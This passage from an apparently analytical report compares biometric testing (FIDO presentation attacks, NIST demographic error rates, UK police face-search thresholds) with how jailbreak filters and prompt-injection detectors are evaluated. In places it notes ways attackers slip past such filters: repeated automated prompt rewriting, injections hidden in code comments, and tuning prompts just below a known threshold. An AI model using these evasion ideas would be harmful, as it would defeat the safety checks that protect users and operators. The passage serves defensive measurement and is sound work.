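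Resampling doesn't work when the original data contain no errors, because no new sample contains any either and the bound is zero. In that case FIDO uses the rule of 3. For false accepts, it counts pairs as if they were independent. For false rejects, it counts people, so with 25 people and no rejections the 80% bound is 1.61/25, or 6.4%, just under the 7% limit. A developer whose detector flags nothing should follow the false-reject method and use the number of users or templates in the formula.

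### Strangers and attackers

The false accept rate, like the false match rate, covers only strangers who make no special effort to impersonate the user. NIST gives this as one reason not to rely on biometrics alone, and allows them only together with a physical device. FIDO tests for presentation attacks separately.

For this test, the laboratory registers 15 people and copies their fingers or faces using 14 methods. Copies made by the same method are called a species, and photographs from two models of printer count as two species. Six species must be Level A attacks, such as printed photographs, which a layperson could prepare in a day with ordinary equipment. Eight are Level B attacks, such as paper masks and gelatin fingers, which can take up to a week and some skill and specialized equipment. The test excludes Level C attacks, such as silicone masks, which experts spend longer preparing.

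The laboratory makes 15 copies for each of the 14 species, 210 in all, and presents each copy ten times, so there are 150 attacks per species. To meet the 7% limit, a phone may accept at most 10 of the 150 for each species. Unlike the limits for strangers, this limit applies to the measured rate. If every species had a true success rate of 5% and all trials were independent, the phone would pass all 14 tests only about 14% of the time. FIDO expects manufacturers to aim well below the limits for reasons like this.

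An accepted copy has beaten the whole system. It got past the attack detector and also matched the owner's record. ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing presentation attack detection, has separate measures for the detector alone:

- The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks of one species that the detector classifies as genuine. This is the miss rate for that species.
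- The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine presentations that the detector classifies as attacks. This is the false positive rate.

The difference between testing the system and testing the detector also matters for jailbreak filters. A prompt can get past the filter, but the attack still fails if the model then refuses. Developers should say whether they counted prompts that got past the filter or attacks that succeeded against the whole system.

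Biometric researchers often compare detectors by fixing APCER at a low value such as 5% and reporting BPCER at that threshold. *FD-MAD* (Paulo, Proença and Neves, 2026) does this for a detector of face morphs, which blend two people's photographs and could let both use the same passport. Papers on injection detectors usually fix the false positive rate instead. A fixed miss rate suits a border post, where officers can recheck travelers the detector stops by mistake.

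### The average and the worst species

APCER is calculated separately for each species, and testers usually report every species and highlight the worst. FIDO requires the laboratory's report to state the success rate of the most successful species. The two detectors below are invented, each tested against 14 species with 150 attacks per species.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Misses for each of 13 species | 15 of 150 | 0 of 150 |
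| Misses for the remaining species | 15 of 150 | 150 of 150 |
| Average miss rate | 10% | 7.1% |
| Worst miss rate | 10% | 100% |

Detector B has the better average, but anyone who knows about the remaining species can get past it every time. The average also depends on which attacks the laboratory chose. Adding 14 more kinds of printed photograph, all of which Detector B catches, would cut its average to 3.6% without making it any safer, since its worst rate would still be 100%. An average over jailbreak families can be lowered in much the same way, because a benchmark may contain many old attacks that every filter catches.

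The worst measured rate tends to be too high because it is the highest of 14 noisy measurements. With 150 attacks per species, a detector that truly misses 5% of the attacks from every species will typically have a worst measured rate of about 8%. Publishing the number of attacks next to each rate lets readers allow for this.

Khodabakhsh and Akhtar (2021), in *Unknown Presentation Attack Detection Against Rational Attackers*, used game theory to argue for the worst case. The defender chooses a detector, and the attacker then chooses a species i with the highest payoff:

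u_i = r(1 − p_i) − c_f × p_i − c_i

Here r is the reward for success, p_i is the detection rate for the species, c_f is the penalty for getting caught, and c_i is the cost of the attack. If attacks cost nothing, the attacker picks the species with the lowest detection rate, and can learn which one by trial and error or from other attackers. The defender should therefore maximize the lowest detection rate, since improving the average may achieve nothing.

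The argument is convincing for well-informed attackers. But many attackers are not well informed, and some will use the first method they find, so the average over attacks in real traffic is still some indication of how much harm gets through. However, a developer rarely knows the mix of attacks in advance, and it changes once attackers learn of a successful method.

### Attacks that are not on the list

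A list of species can include only attacks that somebody has thought of. To estimate how well detectors catch attacks not on the list, Khodabakhsh and Akhtar used a collection of face videos with 13 attack species, including masks, makeup and replayed video. They left one species out of training, tested the detector on it, and repeated this for all 13. They measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the miss rate equals the false alarm rate.

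The combined detector's worst equal error rate was 8.5% when it had trained on examples of every attack type, and 27.8% on attack types it had not seen. Five earlier detectors had worst rates between 28.5% and 72.3%. One of them made no errors on two of the unseen attack types but had an equal error rate of 43.5% on makeup that people wore to hide their identity.

These figures are rough. The test used only 65 genuine videos, so by the rule of 3, even a result with no false alarms would not have supported a false alarm rate below about 4.6%. Each species' equal error rate is also measured at its own threshold, while a working detector has to use one threshold for all species. But Paulo and colleagues describe the same drop on unseen attacks as a common problem for detectors of face morphs.

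Adding five videos of each previously unseen species reduced the worst equal error rate for one version of Khodabakhsh and Akhtar's detector from 33.5% to 18.3%. Developers of jailbreak filters can similarly leave each attack family out of training in turn and publish the lowest detection rate, then measure how quickly the filter improves after a few examples of the omitted family.

Leaving out a species still doesn't test the detector against attackers who study it and design something to beat it. Khodabakhsh and Akhtar treated such attacks as a separate category that makes the detector useless. They did not try to solve the problem, and knew of no way to prove that a detector resists these attacks. FIDO addresses the problem to a limited extent by requiring four of the eight Level B species to be tailored to the product's technology, but the laboratory gives the manufacturer its recipes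 well before the test. A certificate is therefore evidence about 14 known methods, most of which attackers could have used against any similar phone.

The comparison with jailbreaks is weakest when attackers can try repeatedly. Someone who wants to improve a gelatin finger has to make another one, and the phone limits how often they can try it. NIST allows ten failures in a row if the system has good enough attack detection, then requires a delay of at least 30 seconds before each further try and requires biometric sign-in to be turned off after 100 failures. Even so, an attack that works 7% of the time has a 52% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries. Someone attacking a jailbreak filter can have software rewrite a prompt thousands of times and spread the attempts over many accounts. By the rule of 3, an attack with a 1% chance of success per try has a 95% chance of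 succeeding at least once in 300 independent tries.

A miss rate for a fixed list of jailbreaks is thus a much weaker assurance than the same rate for a list of masks. Developers could make it more informative by also copying FIDO's levels of effort. They could report separately on prompts anyone can copy from the internet, attacks a skilled person developed in a week, and automated searches against the filter itself, and state the number of tries allowed in each case.

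### What gets published

In its report to FIDO, the laboratory has to describe the system, the thresholds, the test conditions and the participants, including how it recruited them and how closely they resemble the intended users. It also reports the false accept and false reject rates with their estimated uncertainty, and explains any departure from the standard procedure. For attacks, it reports how it made each attack species, how much effort that took, how experienced the attackers were and how often they succeeded.

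Most of this does not have to be made public. The laboratory may give the report only to the manufacturer and FIDO, and only the manufacturer may pass it on. The certificate shows the level and its limit on successful attacks. A buyer can therefore learn that no tested species fooled a phone more than 7% of the time, but not which species succeeded most often.

Academic research on authentication has often had lower standards. *Robust Performance Metrics for Authentication Systems* (Sugrim, Liu and colleagues, NDSS security conference, 2019) reviewed 38 recently proposed systems and found flaws in how 36 of them reported performance. There was no common reporting practice. Some flaws made results look better than they were, while others prevented readers from comparing systems or reproducing the results.

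Sugrim and colleagues also showed that ranking systems by a single summary figure can put them in the wrong order. The SVC2004 system had an equal error rate of 18.5%, slightly better than the 19.8% of a keystroke-based system. But with the threshold set to let in 10% of unauthorized users, the keystroke system admitted 77.6% of authorized users and SVC2004 admitted 60.0%. They recommend publishing the whole ROC curve and a chart of how often each score occurs among authorized and unauthorized users.

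## NIST face recognition tests: one threshold, different error rates by group

NIST's sign-in rules limit false matches to one in 10,000 for every demographic group, with one threshold for everyone. That limit is hard to meet because, in NIST's own tests of face recognition software, many algorithms at a fixed threshold produce about 100 times as many false matches among people born in some countries as among people born in others.

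NIST has run these tests in some form since 2000 and now runs them continuously. Developers submit finished software, and NIST runs it on photographs that they never see. NIST does not retrain or adapt the software, since customers don't usually do so either. The procedure for each algorithm has three steps:

1. Compare millions of pairs of photographs of different people and record the similarity scores.
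2. Set the threshold so that only a target share of those pairs, such as 0.003%, reach it.
3. Keep that threshold and measure the error rates of each group.

This is the same quantile rule that sets a safety classifier's threshold from the scores of harmless inputs. Many academic studies instead choose a separate threshold for each group, so that every group has the same false match rate, and compare only the false non-match rates. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) object that this hides the differences in false matches, because nearly all real systems use one threshold. Similarly, when researchers report an injection detector's detection rate at a 1% false positive rate on each of several datasets, every dataset gets its own threshold, and readers can't tell how much the false positive rates would differ at a single threshold.

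### The 2019 study

Grother and colleagues tested 189 mostly commercial algorithms on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from US government records and included mugshots, visa photos, border crossing photos and photos from applications for immigration benefits.

To study how error rates differ by country of birth, NIST set a threshold for each of 126 algorithms, targeting a false match rate of 0.003% on 93 million comparisons of mugshots. It then compared 442,019 application photos with 441,517 photos of other people, for a total of 195 billion comparisons. NIST used photos of people from 24 countries with fairly little long-distance immigration so that country of birth could serve as a rough proxy for race.

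One of the more accurate algorithms falsely matched two people of the same sex born in Poland 0.0046% of the time. For two people born in Vietnam, the rate was 0.24%, about 50 times as high. Rates within East Africa were often around 100 times the target, which Grother and colleagues compare to replacing a four-digit PIN with a two-digit one. Women usually had two to five times as many false matches as men, and rates were higher for children and the elderly than for middle-aged adults.

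False non-match rates usually differed between groups by a factor of less than three. They varied much more between algorithms, from below 0.5% to above 10%. Which groups had higher rates depended on the photographs. Black people had the lowest rates in mugshots, which police take with standardized lighting, but in the lower-quality border photos, people born in Africa and the Caribbean tended to have higher rates than others.

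In every country, the false match rate also rose more than tenfold when the researchers compared people of the same age, sex and country rather than random pairs. Someone using a stolen passport would probably pick one belonging to a similar person, so random pairs understate the risk.

The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* replies that large ratios can describe small rates. Outside Somalia, nearly all the comparisons between countries gave false match rates below 1%. The paper cites one algorithm with a false match rate of 0.025% for Black men and 0.1% for Black women. At such rates a stranger could rarely unlock a particular phone, although 0.1% is still ten times NIST's current limit. The rates are much less reassuring for searches, because at 0.1% per comparison a search of 1,000 people wrongly returns somebody 63% of the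 time.

### The current tables

NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a web page with a table last updated in March 2025, gives each algorithm's best and worst false match rates across 50 groups, defined by five regions, five age ranges and two sexes. The threshold gives an overall false match rate of 0.003%. A second table gives false non-match rates by region, but at a stricter threshold and on different photographs. The page therefore doesn't report both error rates at the same operating point, although Grother and colleagues had called for this.

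NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes a database search test with 349,746 people on file and eight groups. In the examples it highlights, the false positive identification rate was about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, and about 19 times as high for West African women. With one algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women.

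Some of these differences come from the database. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* (2022) gives an approximate formula for a search that compares the new photo with every person on file:

FPIR_i ≈ Σ_j FMR_ij × n_j

Here FPIR_i is the chance that a search for someone from group i wrongly returns a match, FMR_ij is the false match rate between groups i and j, and n_j is the number of people from group j on file. The approximation holds when false matches are rare.

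The test database contained 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. If women falsely match only women from their own region, adjusting for these numbers lowers the ratio of 200 to about 60 and raises the ratio of 19 to about 50. The software may therefore have been almost as bad at telling West African women apart as East Asian women, and the gap between 200 and 19 would mostly reflect how many women from each region were in the database.

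False matches in searches can have serious consequences for the people involved. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using face recognition for surveillance, after its system produced thousands of false matches.

### How a shared threshold produces unequal errors

False match rates differ between groups when photographs of two different people get higher similarity scores in one group than in another. NIST notes that this can happen when a group is under-represented in the training data, and that it happens even with good photographs.

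In an invented example, the scores for photos of two different people follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is 0 in group A and 1 in group B. The scores for two photos of the same person follow an equally wide curve with a mean of 6 in both groups. A threshold of 3.72 gives group A a false match rate of 0.01%. That threshold is 2.72 standard deviations above group B's mean, so group B's false match rate is 0.33%, or 33 times as high. Both groups have a false non-match rate of 1.1%.

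The ratio of group B's false match rate to group A's depends on how strict the threshold is. Group B's rate would be nine times as high if group A's were 1%, and 55 times as high if group A's were 0.001%, because a stricter threshold reduces false matches faster in group A than in group B. This matters for safety classifiers because most need very low false positive rates. A detector whose error rates look fairly even across groups at a 5% false positive rate may be very uneven at 0.05%. How quickly the ratio grows depends on the shape of the curves' tails, though, and Grother and colleagues saw very similar trends at other thresholds.

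### Three remedies

The operator in this example could raise the threshold for everyone, use a separate threshold for each group, or get a better algorithm. The last row assumes that the new algorithm lowers group B's scores for pairs of different people to group A's level.

| Remedy | False matches, A | False matches, B | False non-matches, A | False non-matches, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (threshold 3.72) | 0.01% | 0.33% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
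| Threshold of 4.72 for everyone | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 10% | 10% |
| 3.72 for A, 4.72 for B | 0.01% | 0.01% | 1.1% | 10% |
| Better algorithm (threshold 3.72) | 0.01% | 0.01% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The table can also describe a safety classifier, with false positives in place of false matches and misses in place of false non-matches. Group B would be people whose harmless messages resemble attacks, such as security staff.

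Raising the threshold for everyone brings group B within the limit, but both groups then have nine times as many false non-matches. Group A's only benefit is a false match rate far lower than the policy required. Grother and colleagues suggest that an operator might tolerate the higher rate if the affected group is rare, and give the example of elderly people entering a nightclub. But the few elderly visitors would still face that higher rate. A strict threshold can also be hard to maintain. British police raised the threshold for searches of their face database, then later lowered it again.

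Separate thresholds spare group A, but they give group B nine times as many false non-matches as group A. The system also needs each person's group. A border gate could read it from a passport, but Grother and colleagues warn that thieves would then want passports from the groups with low thresholds, and a black market might develop. The operator would also have to collect demographic information and test every group to find its threshold.

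A safety classifier would have a similar problem if it gave self-declared security researchers a more lenient threshold. In the example, an attacker who successfully posed as one would get past the classifier 10% of the time instead of 1.1%. Separate thresholds for emails and source code are easier to justify, because the operator can tell them apart without asking the user. But an attacker who knows that source code has the more lenient threshold can hide an injection in a code comment.

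A better algorithm avoids these trade-offs, and there is some evidence that developers can build one. Several algorithms from China had low false match rates on East Asian faces, and some search algorithms, including one from the French company Idemia, had no detectable differences in false positives between groups. Diverse training data may help, but the 2019 study did not test what caused the differences. Also, the few algorithms from India and Bangladesh showed no similar improvement on South Asian faces.

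An operator can't fix the algorithm by changing a setting, so this remedy depends on the developer. Grother and colleagues observed that developers who enter NIST's tests mainly want to reduce their overall false non-match rate. Publishing each group's false match rate gives them a reason to improve those rates too.

### Putting the difference into one number

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting — Part 10* (2024) standardizes how to report differences in error rates between groups. For two groups, a tester can report the difference or the ratio. False match rates of 1% and 3%, for example, differ by two percentage points and have a ratio of 3. For more groups, the standard's measure is the highest rate divided by the geometric mean of all the rates (the nth root of the product of n rates). NIST also publishes the ratio of the highest rate to the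 lowest.

The invented algorithms below have these false match rates per 100,000 comparisons:

| | Algorithm P | Algorithm Q | P after an improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 1 | 20 | 0.01 |
| Group 2 | 2 | 20 | 2 |
| Group 3 | 4 | 40 | 4 |
| Group 4 | 32 | 40 | 32 |
| Geometric mean | 4 | 28.3 | 1.26 |
| Worst ÷ best | 32 | 2 | 3,200 |
| Worst ÷ geometric mean | 8 | 1.4 | 25 |

Algorithm Q is worse than P for every group, yet it looks much fairer on both measures. When P's developer reduces errors in group 1 and changes nothing else, both measures get worse. The geometric mean is less sensitive than the best rate to a single very low value, but both ratios require dividing by zero if any group has no errors.

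The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, avoids that problem, and the ISO/IEC standard also includes it. It runs from 0, when all groups have the same rate, toward 1. But a useless system can get a perfect score on any measure of equality alone. In *Fairness, Demographic Differentials, and ISO 19795-10 Updates*, Vemury and Howard (2022) point out that software that declares every pair of faces a match would score as perfectly fair. They suggest considering only algorithms that no other algorithm beats on both fairness and accuracy, a rule that reduced 127 candidates to nine.

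NIST's sign-in limit applies to each group's rate rather than the ratio between groups. The limit is ten per 100,000, which P meets for three groups and Q meets for none. Checking each group's rate against this limit seems a better way to choose between P and Q than comparing their ratios. An operator of a safety classifier could likewise set a maximum false positive rate for every group and also publish the ratios.

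*Summarizing Demographic Differentials* (NIST IR 8429), a 2022 NIST draft, favored the ratio of the worst group's error rate to the geometric mean across groups. According to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*, nearly all algorithms scored between 1 and 2 on this measure for false non-matches, but scores for false matches ranged from about 6 to over 300. Corsight AI announced that it had achieved equal false match rates for men and women across its Black and white test groups, but its score over all of NIST's groups was 20.63. Both can be true because the company's claim covered far fewer groups.

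A developer who reports differences between groups should therefore say which groups the test included. Grother and colleagues also ask for the system's purpose, the type of error, whether the threshold is fixed, the target false positive rate, the consequences of errors and how people can get them corrected. All of this also applies to safety classifiers. The hardest part would be collecting enough data. By the rule of 3, showing a false positive rate below 0.1% in each of 50 groups would take 150,000 independent harmless prompts in total, even if the classifier flagged none of them.

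### Sheep, goats, lambs and wolves

Error rates also differ between individuals in the same group. George Doddington and colleagues divided the speakers in NIST's 1998 speaker recognition evaluation into four classes:

- Sheep are ordinary speakers, whom systems recognize well.
- Goats are hard to recognize and account for a large share of the misses.
- Lambs are easy to imitate, because other people's voices score highly against their records.
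- Wolves are good at imitating others, because their voices score highly against other people's records.

Wolves in this sense need not be trying to deceive anyone. Identical twins, an extreme case, falsely match each other at every practical threshold in NIST's face recognition tests, whatever the average false match rate for their group.

As with false alarms that cluster on a few users, a group's average rate can't show how the errors are spread within the group.

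A safety classifier usually has no stored record to compare each user with, so lambs and wolves both correspond to harmless users whose messages keep scoring high. Developers could count false alarms per user and publish how many users get more than, say, ten a month. Goats correspond to attackers whose messages score low, but this comparison is weaker because attackers may have worked hard to get low scores.

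### New photographs, old threshold

Grother and colleagues set their thresholds on mugshots and then applied them to application photos. Both kinds are well-lit portraits, and NIST told the software which kind it was processing. Many algorithms still had about the intended false match rate for Eastern European men, but three, including one from SenseTime and one from Panasonic, had high false match rates for almost every combination of countries. The researchers concluded that such thresholds are "not portable" between the two kinds of image.

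NIST advises operators to measure accuracy with their own software on their own images. Likewise, an operator who moves an injection detector from emails to source code, or from English to another language, would need to test it on harmless samples of the new text. Resetting the threshold can bring the overall false positive rate back to its target, but it doesn't make the rates equal across groups. The three face recognition algorithms with high false positive rates everywhere still had the usual differences between countries.

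## The UK police database: a threshold raised, then lowered

In September 2024, British police chiefs learned that their national face search software suggested the wrong person far more often for some groups than for others. They had the threshold raised, then had it lowered the next month because forces were getting fewer leads.

Police use the software when they have a picture of someone they can't name, usually from CCTV, a phone, a doorbell camera or social media. The software compares this picture, called the probe, with custody photographs in the Police National Database. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the software reports that the database holds about 19 million photographs and that police run about 25,000 searches a month. In all of 2021 they ran nearly 20,000, according to Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing*.

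A search returns a list of candidates whose similarity scores exceed a set threshold, up to a set maximum number. Without a threshold, every search returns a full list, even if the person isn't on file. A strict threshold leaves many lists empty. A trained operator looks through the candidates and passes any apparent match to the investigating officer, who is supposed to find other evidence before acting on it. The threshold therefore determines how many faces people have to review, much as a misuse monitor's threshold determines how many cases go to human reviewers.

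### The laboratory's test

The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, tested the software for the Home Office, the interior ministry. The laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test that used photographs of 401 actors, extras and police cadets, along with about 180,000 real custody photographs. The custody photographs were split evenly between men and women and between Asian, Black and white people. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people who had a photograph on file and 3,914 for people who did not.

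With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. The laboratory then applied five thresholds:

| Threshold | Searches that found the right person | Searches for someone not on file that returned a match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% |

Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 eliminates more than nine tenths of the false positives and lowers the correct identification rate by less than one percentage point. Raising it from 0.80 to 0.90 eliminates the remaining false positives but lowers the correct identification rate by another seven points.

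The averages hide large differences between groups:

| Group | False positives at 0.80 | False positives at 0.85 | Misses at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 0.0% | 8.7% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| Black | 5.5% | 0.6% | 13.1% |
| White women | 0.1% | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 1.2% | 9.9% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 0.0% | 17.0% |

At a threshold of 0.80, searches for Black women returned a wrong person 9.9% of the time, about 100 times the rate for white women. That ratio is imprecise because the standard error of the white women's rate is as large as the rate itself. But the standard error for Black women is only 2.6 percentage points, so the difference between the two rates is large.

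These errors harm people in the database, who may become suspects, rather than the person in the probe. The wrong candidate usually belongs to the same group as the person in the probe. When the laboratory weighted the searches to match arrest figures, Black women made up about 1% of the people searched for and 9% of the wrong top candidates at a threshold of 0.70.

At 0.85, the laboratory found that the differences in false positives between groups were not statistically significant. The 3,914 searches produced only about eight false positives, and roughly seven of them came from photographs of Black women. A few of the 60 Black women in the test could have produced all seven. So the result doesn't show that the groups have equal rates at 0.85. The laboratory counts a system as equitable if its differences are not statistically significant, so a smaller test would make the same software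 more likely to qualify.

The laboratory also found that a stricter threshold reduced the number of wrong candidates in every group but made their distribution across groups more unequal. At a threshold of 0.90 there were no false positives, but the misses differed significantly between groups. Among people who were on file, the software failed to return Black people six times as often as Asian people.

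### Fewer leads

*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reconstructs the dispute from documents of the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates British forces. After chiefs learned of the findings, the NPCC ordered a threshold high enough to reduce the bias significantly. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, about 10,500 fewer searches would return a possible match each month.

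Forces complained that a once effective tactic now gave "results of limited benefit", and the NPCC reversed its decision the following month. In its documents, the NPCC acknowledges that the higher threshold had greatly reduced the effect of bias by race, age and sex, but says it had also badly hurt operations.

Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the London police's use of face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights and that wrong matches also waste police time. The Home Office replied that it took the findings seriously, that it had bought a new algorithm, and that trained officers review every result before anyone acts on it.

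The fall from 56% to 14% doesn't show which side was right. Suppose all 14 leads per 100 searches at the stricter threshold were correct. The two invented cases below both fit the published figures.

| Per 100 searches | Few people on file | Many people on file |
|---|---|---|
| Person really is on file | 15 | 50 |
| Correct leads, old threshold | 15 | 47 |
| Searches with only wrong leads, old threshold | 41 | 9 |
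| Correct leads, stricter threshold | 14 | 14 |
| Correct leads lost | 1 | 33 |

In the first case, the stricter threshold was almost entirely an improvement, because the leads that forces complained about losing were wrong. In the second, forces lost most of their correct leads. The second case is possible only if the software finds just 28% of the people who are on file. That is far below the 91.9% found in the laboratory, but blurred CCTV pictures could explain the difference.

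The police could have sampled the searches that lost their leads at the higher threshold and checked how many of those leads further inquiries had confirmed. Similarly, a developer who raises a misuse monitor's threshold and sees alerts fall by three quarters can't tell how many of the lost alerts flagged real misuse until reviewers label a sample of them.

### From 180,000 photographs to 19 million

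The national database is about 106 times as large as the test database, and each extra photograph is another chance of a false match. If errors were independent and the larger database had the same mix of people, the false positive rate would rise from 2.7% to about 94% at a threshold of 0.80, and from 0.2% to about 19% at 0.85. At 0.90, the laboratory saw no false positives, but by the rule of 3 the true rate in the test could have been as high as 0.08%, which would become about 8% in the full database.

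These estimates are rough, and the one for 0.80 is probably too high. The Home Office summary says that at the setting police use, the software returns the right person in over 99% of searches if that person is on file. That rate fits a threshold of 0.80 or lower in the laboratory's table. But before the NPCC raised the threshold, only 56% of real searches returned anybody. That could not happen if 94% of searches for people not on file returned a match.

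One reason may be the quality of the probes. The test used sharp photographs with about 200 pixels between the eyes. A blurred face may score lower against everyone, including the right person. The laboratory warns that the range of scores can change with image quality and that the threshold may need to change with it.

The mix of people in the database also matters. The test database had as many Black women as white men, but in the arrest figures the laboratory cites, Black women make up 1% of arrests and white men 69%. If the national database has that mix, it holds about six times as many photographs of Black women as the test did, but 84 times as many of white women. Assuming women falsely match only women from their own group, the rates at 0.80 would be about 49% for Black women and 8% for white women. The ratio between them would fall from about 100 to six, but both rates would be higher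 than in the test.

A safety classifier that scores each message separately has no database, so this kind of growth doesn't affect it. Growth matters only when a classifier scores many items together, as in a long agent session.

### When reviewers trust the software

The forces' case for a low threshold depends on how well reviewers check the results. If reviewers always rejected wrong faces, a false positive would waste only a few minutes, while a miss could leave a rapist free, so a low threshold would make sense. The laboratory did not test the reviewers. Their job also gets harder as the database grows, because a search of 19 million photographs is more likely to find a stranger who closely resembles the person in the probe image.

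According to the NPCC documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches as of November 2025. On 8 January 2026, police arrested Alvi Choudhury for a burglary committed 100 miles from where he was at the time. Doughty Street Chambers' *Automated facial recognition software* attributes the arrest to a false match by the software and says that Choudhury is claiming damages from Thames Valley Police. Liberty Investigates' *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* also mentions a Black man who received damages from South Wales Police after a wrongful arrest involving face recognition and 13 hours in custody. Nobody has published a rate of such errors. When a member of Parliament asked for an estimate of misidentifications, the Home Office minister Sarah Jones gave none in her written answer, *Police* (Jones, 2026), and referred to a coming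 inspection.

The police inspectorate published that inspection in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarizes press coverage of it. Some investigators didn't know that a match was a lead, not evidence, and some acted on matches without enough further checks. In a small number of cases, officers took inappropriate action because they relied too heavily on a match. Inspectors also found that users had submitted blurred probe images, that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, and that forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted.

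Police made 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), face recognition vendor CaraComp's article on the inspection. If the 74% measures the same thing as the earlier 56% and 14%, police have not gone back to the stricter threshold.

### The replacement

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from Idemia, and the National Physical Laboratory has tested it too. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of that test says the algorithm has settings that combine high accuracy with no significant differences between groups. But at a setting of 0.85, the old algorithm also had no significant differences in false positives and still found 97.4% of the people on file. Such a setting only helps if police use it, and the *Summary* says they can consider changing the new system's settings nationally "as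 a matter of operational policy".

The new system was due to enter service in 2026, but in November the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) said that it would be available to forces from the following year. The government also promised a law requiring independent tests for bias, and a watchdog that could seek a court injunction against a force that breaks the rules. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner welcomed the plan in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) but asked who would determine whether each use of the technology is effective and acceptable, a question that could also be asked about each threshold.

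### Amazon's default

In the UK a senior officer chose the threshold deliberately, but operators elsewhere may leave it at the vendor's default. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Amazon's Rekognition software to compare photographs of all 535 members of Congress with 25,000 public arrest photographs. At the default threshold of 80%, the ACLU got 28 false matches, or about 5% of the searches. People of color made up about 20% of Congress but nearly 40% of the false matches.

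Amazon replied that a threshold of 80% was suitable for recognizing everyday objects, and that police should use 99%. This was a fair objection to treating the ACLU's figure as the error rate of a careful police force. But Amazon had made 80% the default, so a customer who never changed it would get the results that the ACLU got. A company that sells an injection detector can avoid this dispute by providing a separate setting for each use, with the error rates it measured at that setting, or by requiring customers to choose a threshold before the detector will run.

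### Who chose, and who knew

One chief constable sets the threshold for every British force on behalf of the NPCC, according to a second written answer, *Police* (Jones, 2026). The Home Office issues no guidance on it. *Police* (Jones, 2025) describes the Home Office as the system's provider and the forces as its users, who have to satisfy themselves that they are meeting their legal duties on equality. The forces that wanted more leads could therefore press their case with a body that represents chief constables. People whose photographs were in the database had no say and didn't know there was a decision to make.

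The laboratory gave the Home Office its first findings in March 2024, ministers learned of the bias that October, and the public learned of it in December 2025. The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), heard only the week before the public did. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO called this disappointing, given its regular contact with the Home Office and police. In *Biometrics*, another minister's written answer, Hanson (2025) said that the Home Office had briefed the ICO before publication. Both accounts can be true, but the briefing came more than a year too late for the ICO to question the NPCC's reversal.

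The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police were using. Of the two rates that make up an operating point, the Home Office published only the more flattering one, a detection rate of "over 99%" at that threshold. It did not publish the false positive rate, and said only that the software was more likely to wrongly return people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances".

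Police have been more open about live face recognition, which checks passers-by against a list of wanted people. POST, Parliament's science and technology office, reports that some systems use a threshold of 0.6. It says that at this setting, 2,067 of the London police's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were correct. False alerts are easier to count in live use because officers can stop the person and check. The 0.6 threshold is on a different algorithm's scale, so it doesn't mean live searches are more lenient.

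There is some reason to keep a jailbreak filter's threshold secret, because an attacker who can see the scores could adjust a prompt until its score falls just below the threshold. It is less clear how a burglar caught on CCTV could benefit from knowing that the police threshold is 0.80. Even where the threshold has to stay secret, an operator can publish both error rates before and after a change, the reason for the change and the name of whoever approved it.

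## PromptShield: injection detectors compared at low false positive rates

The Home Office published a detection rate without its false positive rate, and developers of injection detectors and jailbreak filters often omitted theirs too. Before 2025 they usually reported accuracy, F1 or AUROC, and a customer can't work out from any of these how many harmless messages a detector will block. *GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from 2024. NVIDIA researchers reported an F1 of 0.960 for a jailbreak detector, and an IBM team reported an AUROC of 0.995.

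If one message in 1,000 is an attack, a detector that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate. F1 avoids that problem but depends on the share of test messages that are attacks. A detector that catches 95% of attacks and flags 5% of harmless messages has an F1 of 0.95 when half the messages are attacks, and about 0.04 when one in 1,000 is.

### An argument from privacy research

Computer security researchers had long designed detectors around low false positive rates. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued for doing the same with membership inference, a privacy attack in which the attacker tries to work out whether a particular record was in a model's training data.

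One imaginary attack identifies a known 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else. Another is right 50.05% of the time about every user. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first seriously threatens anyone's privacy.

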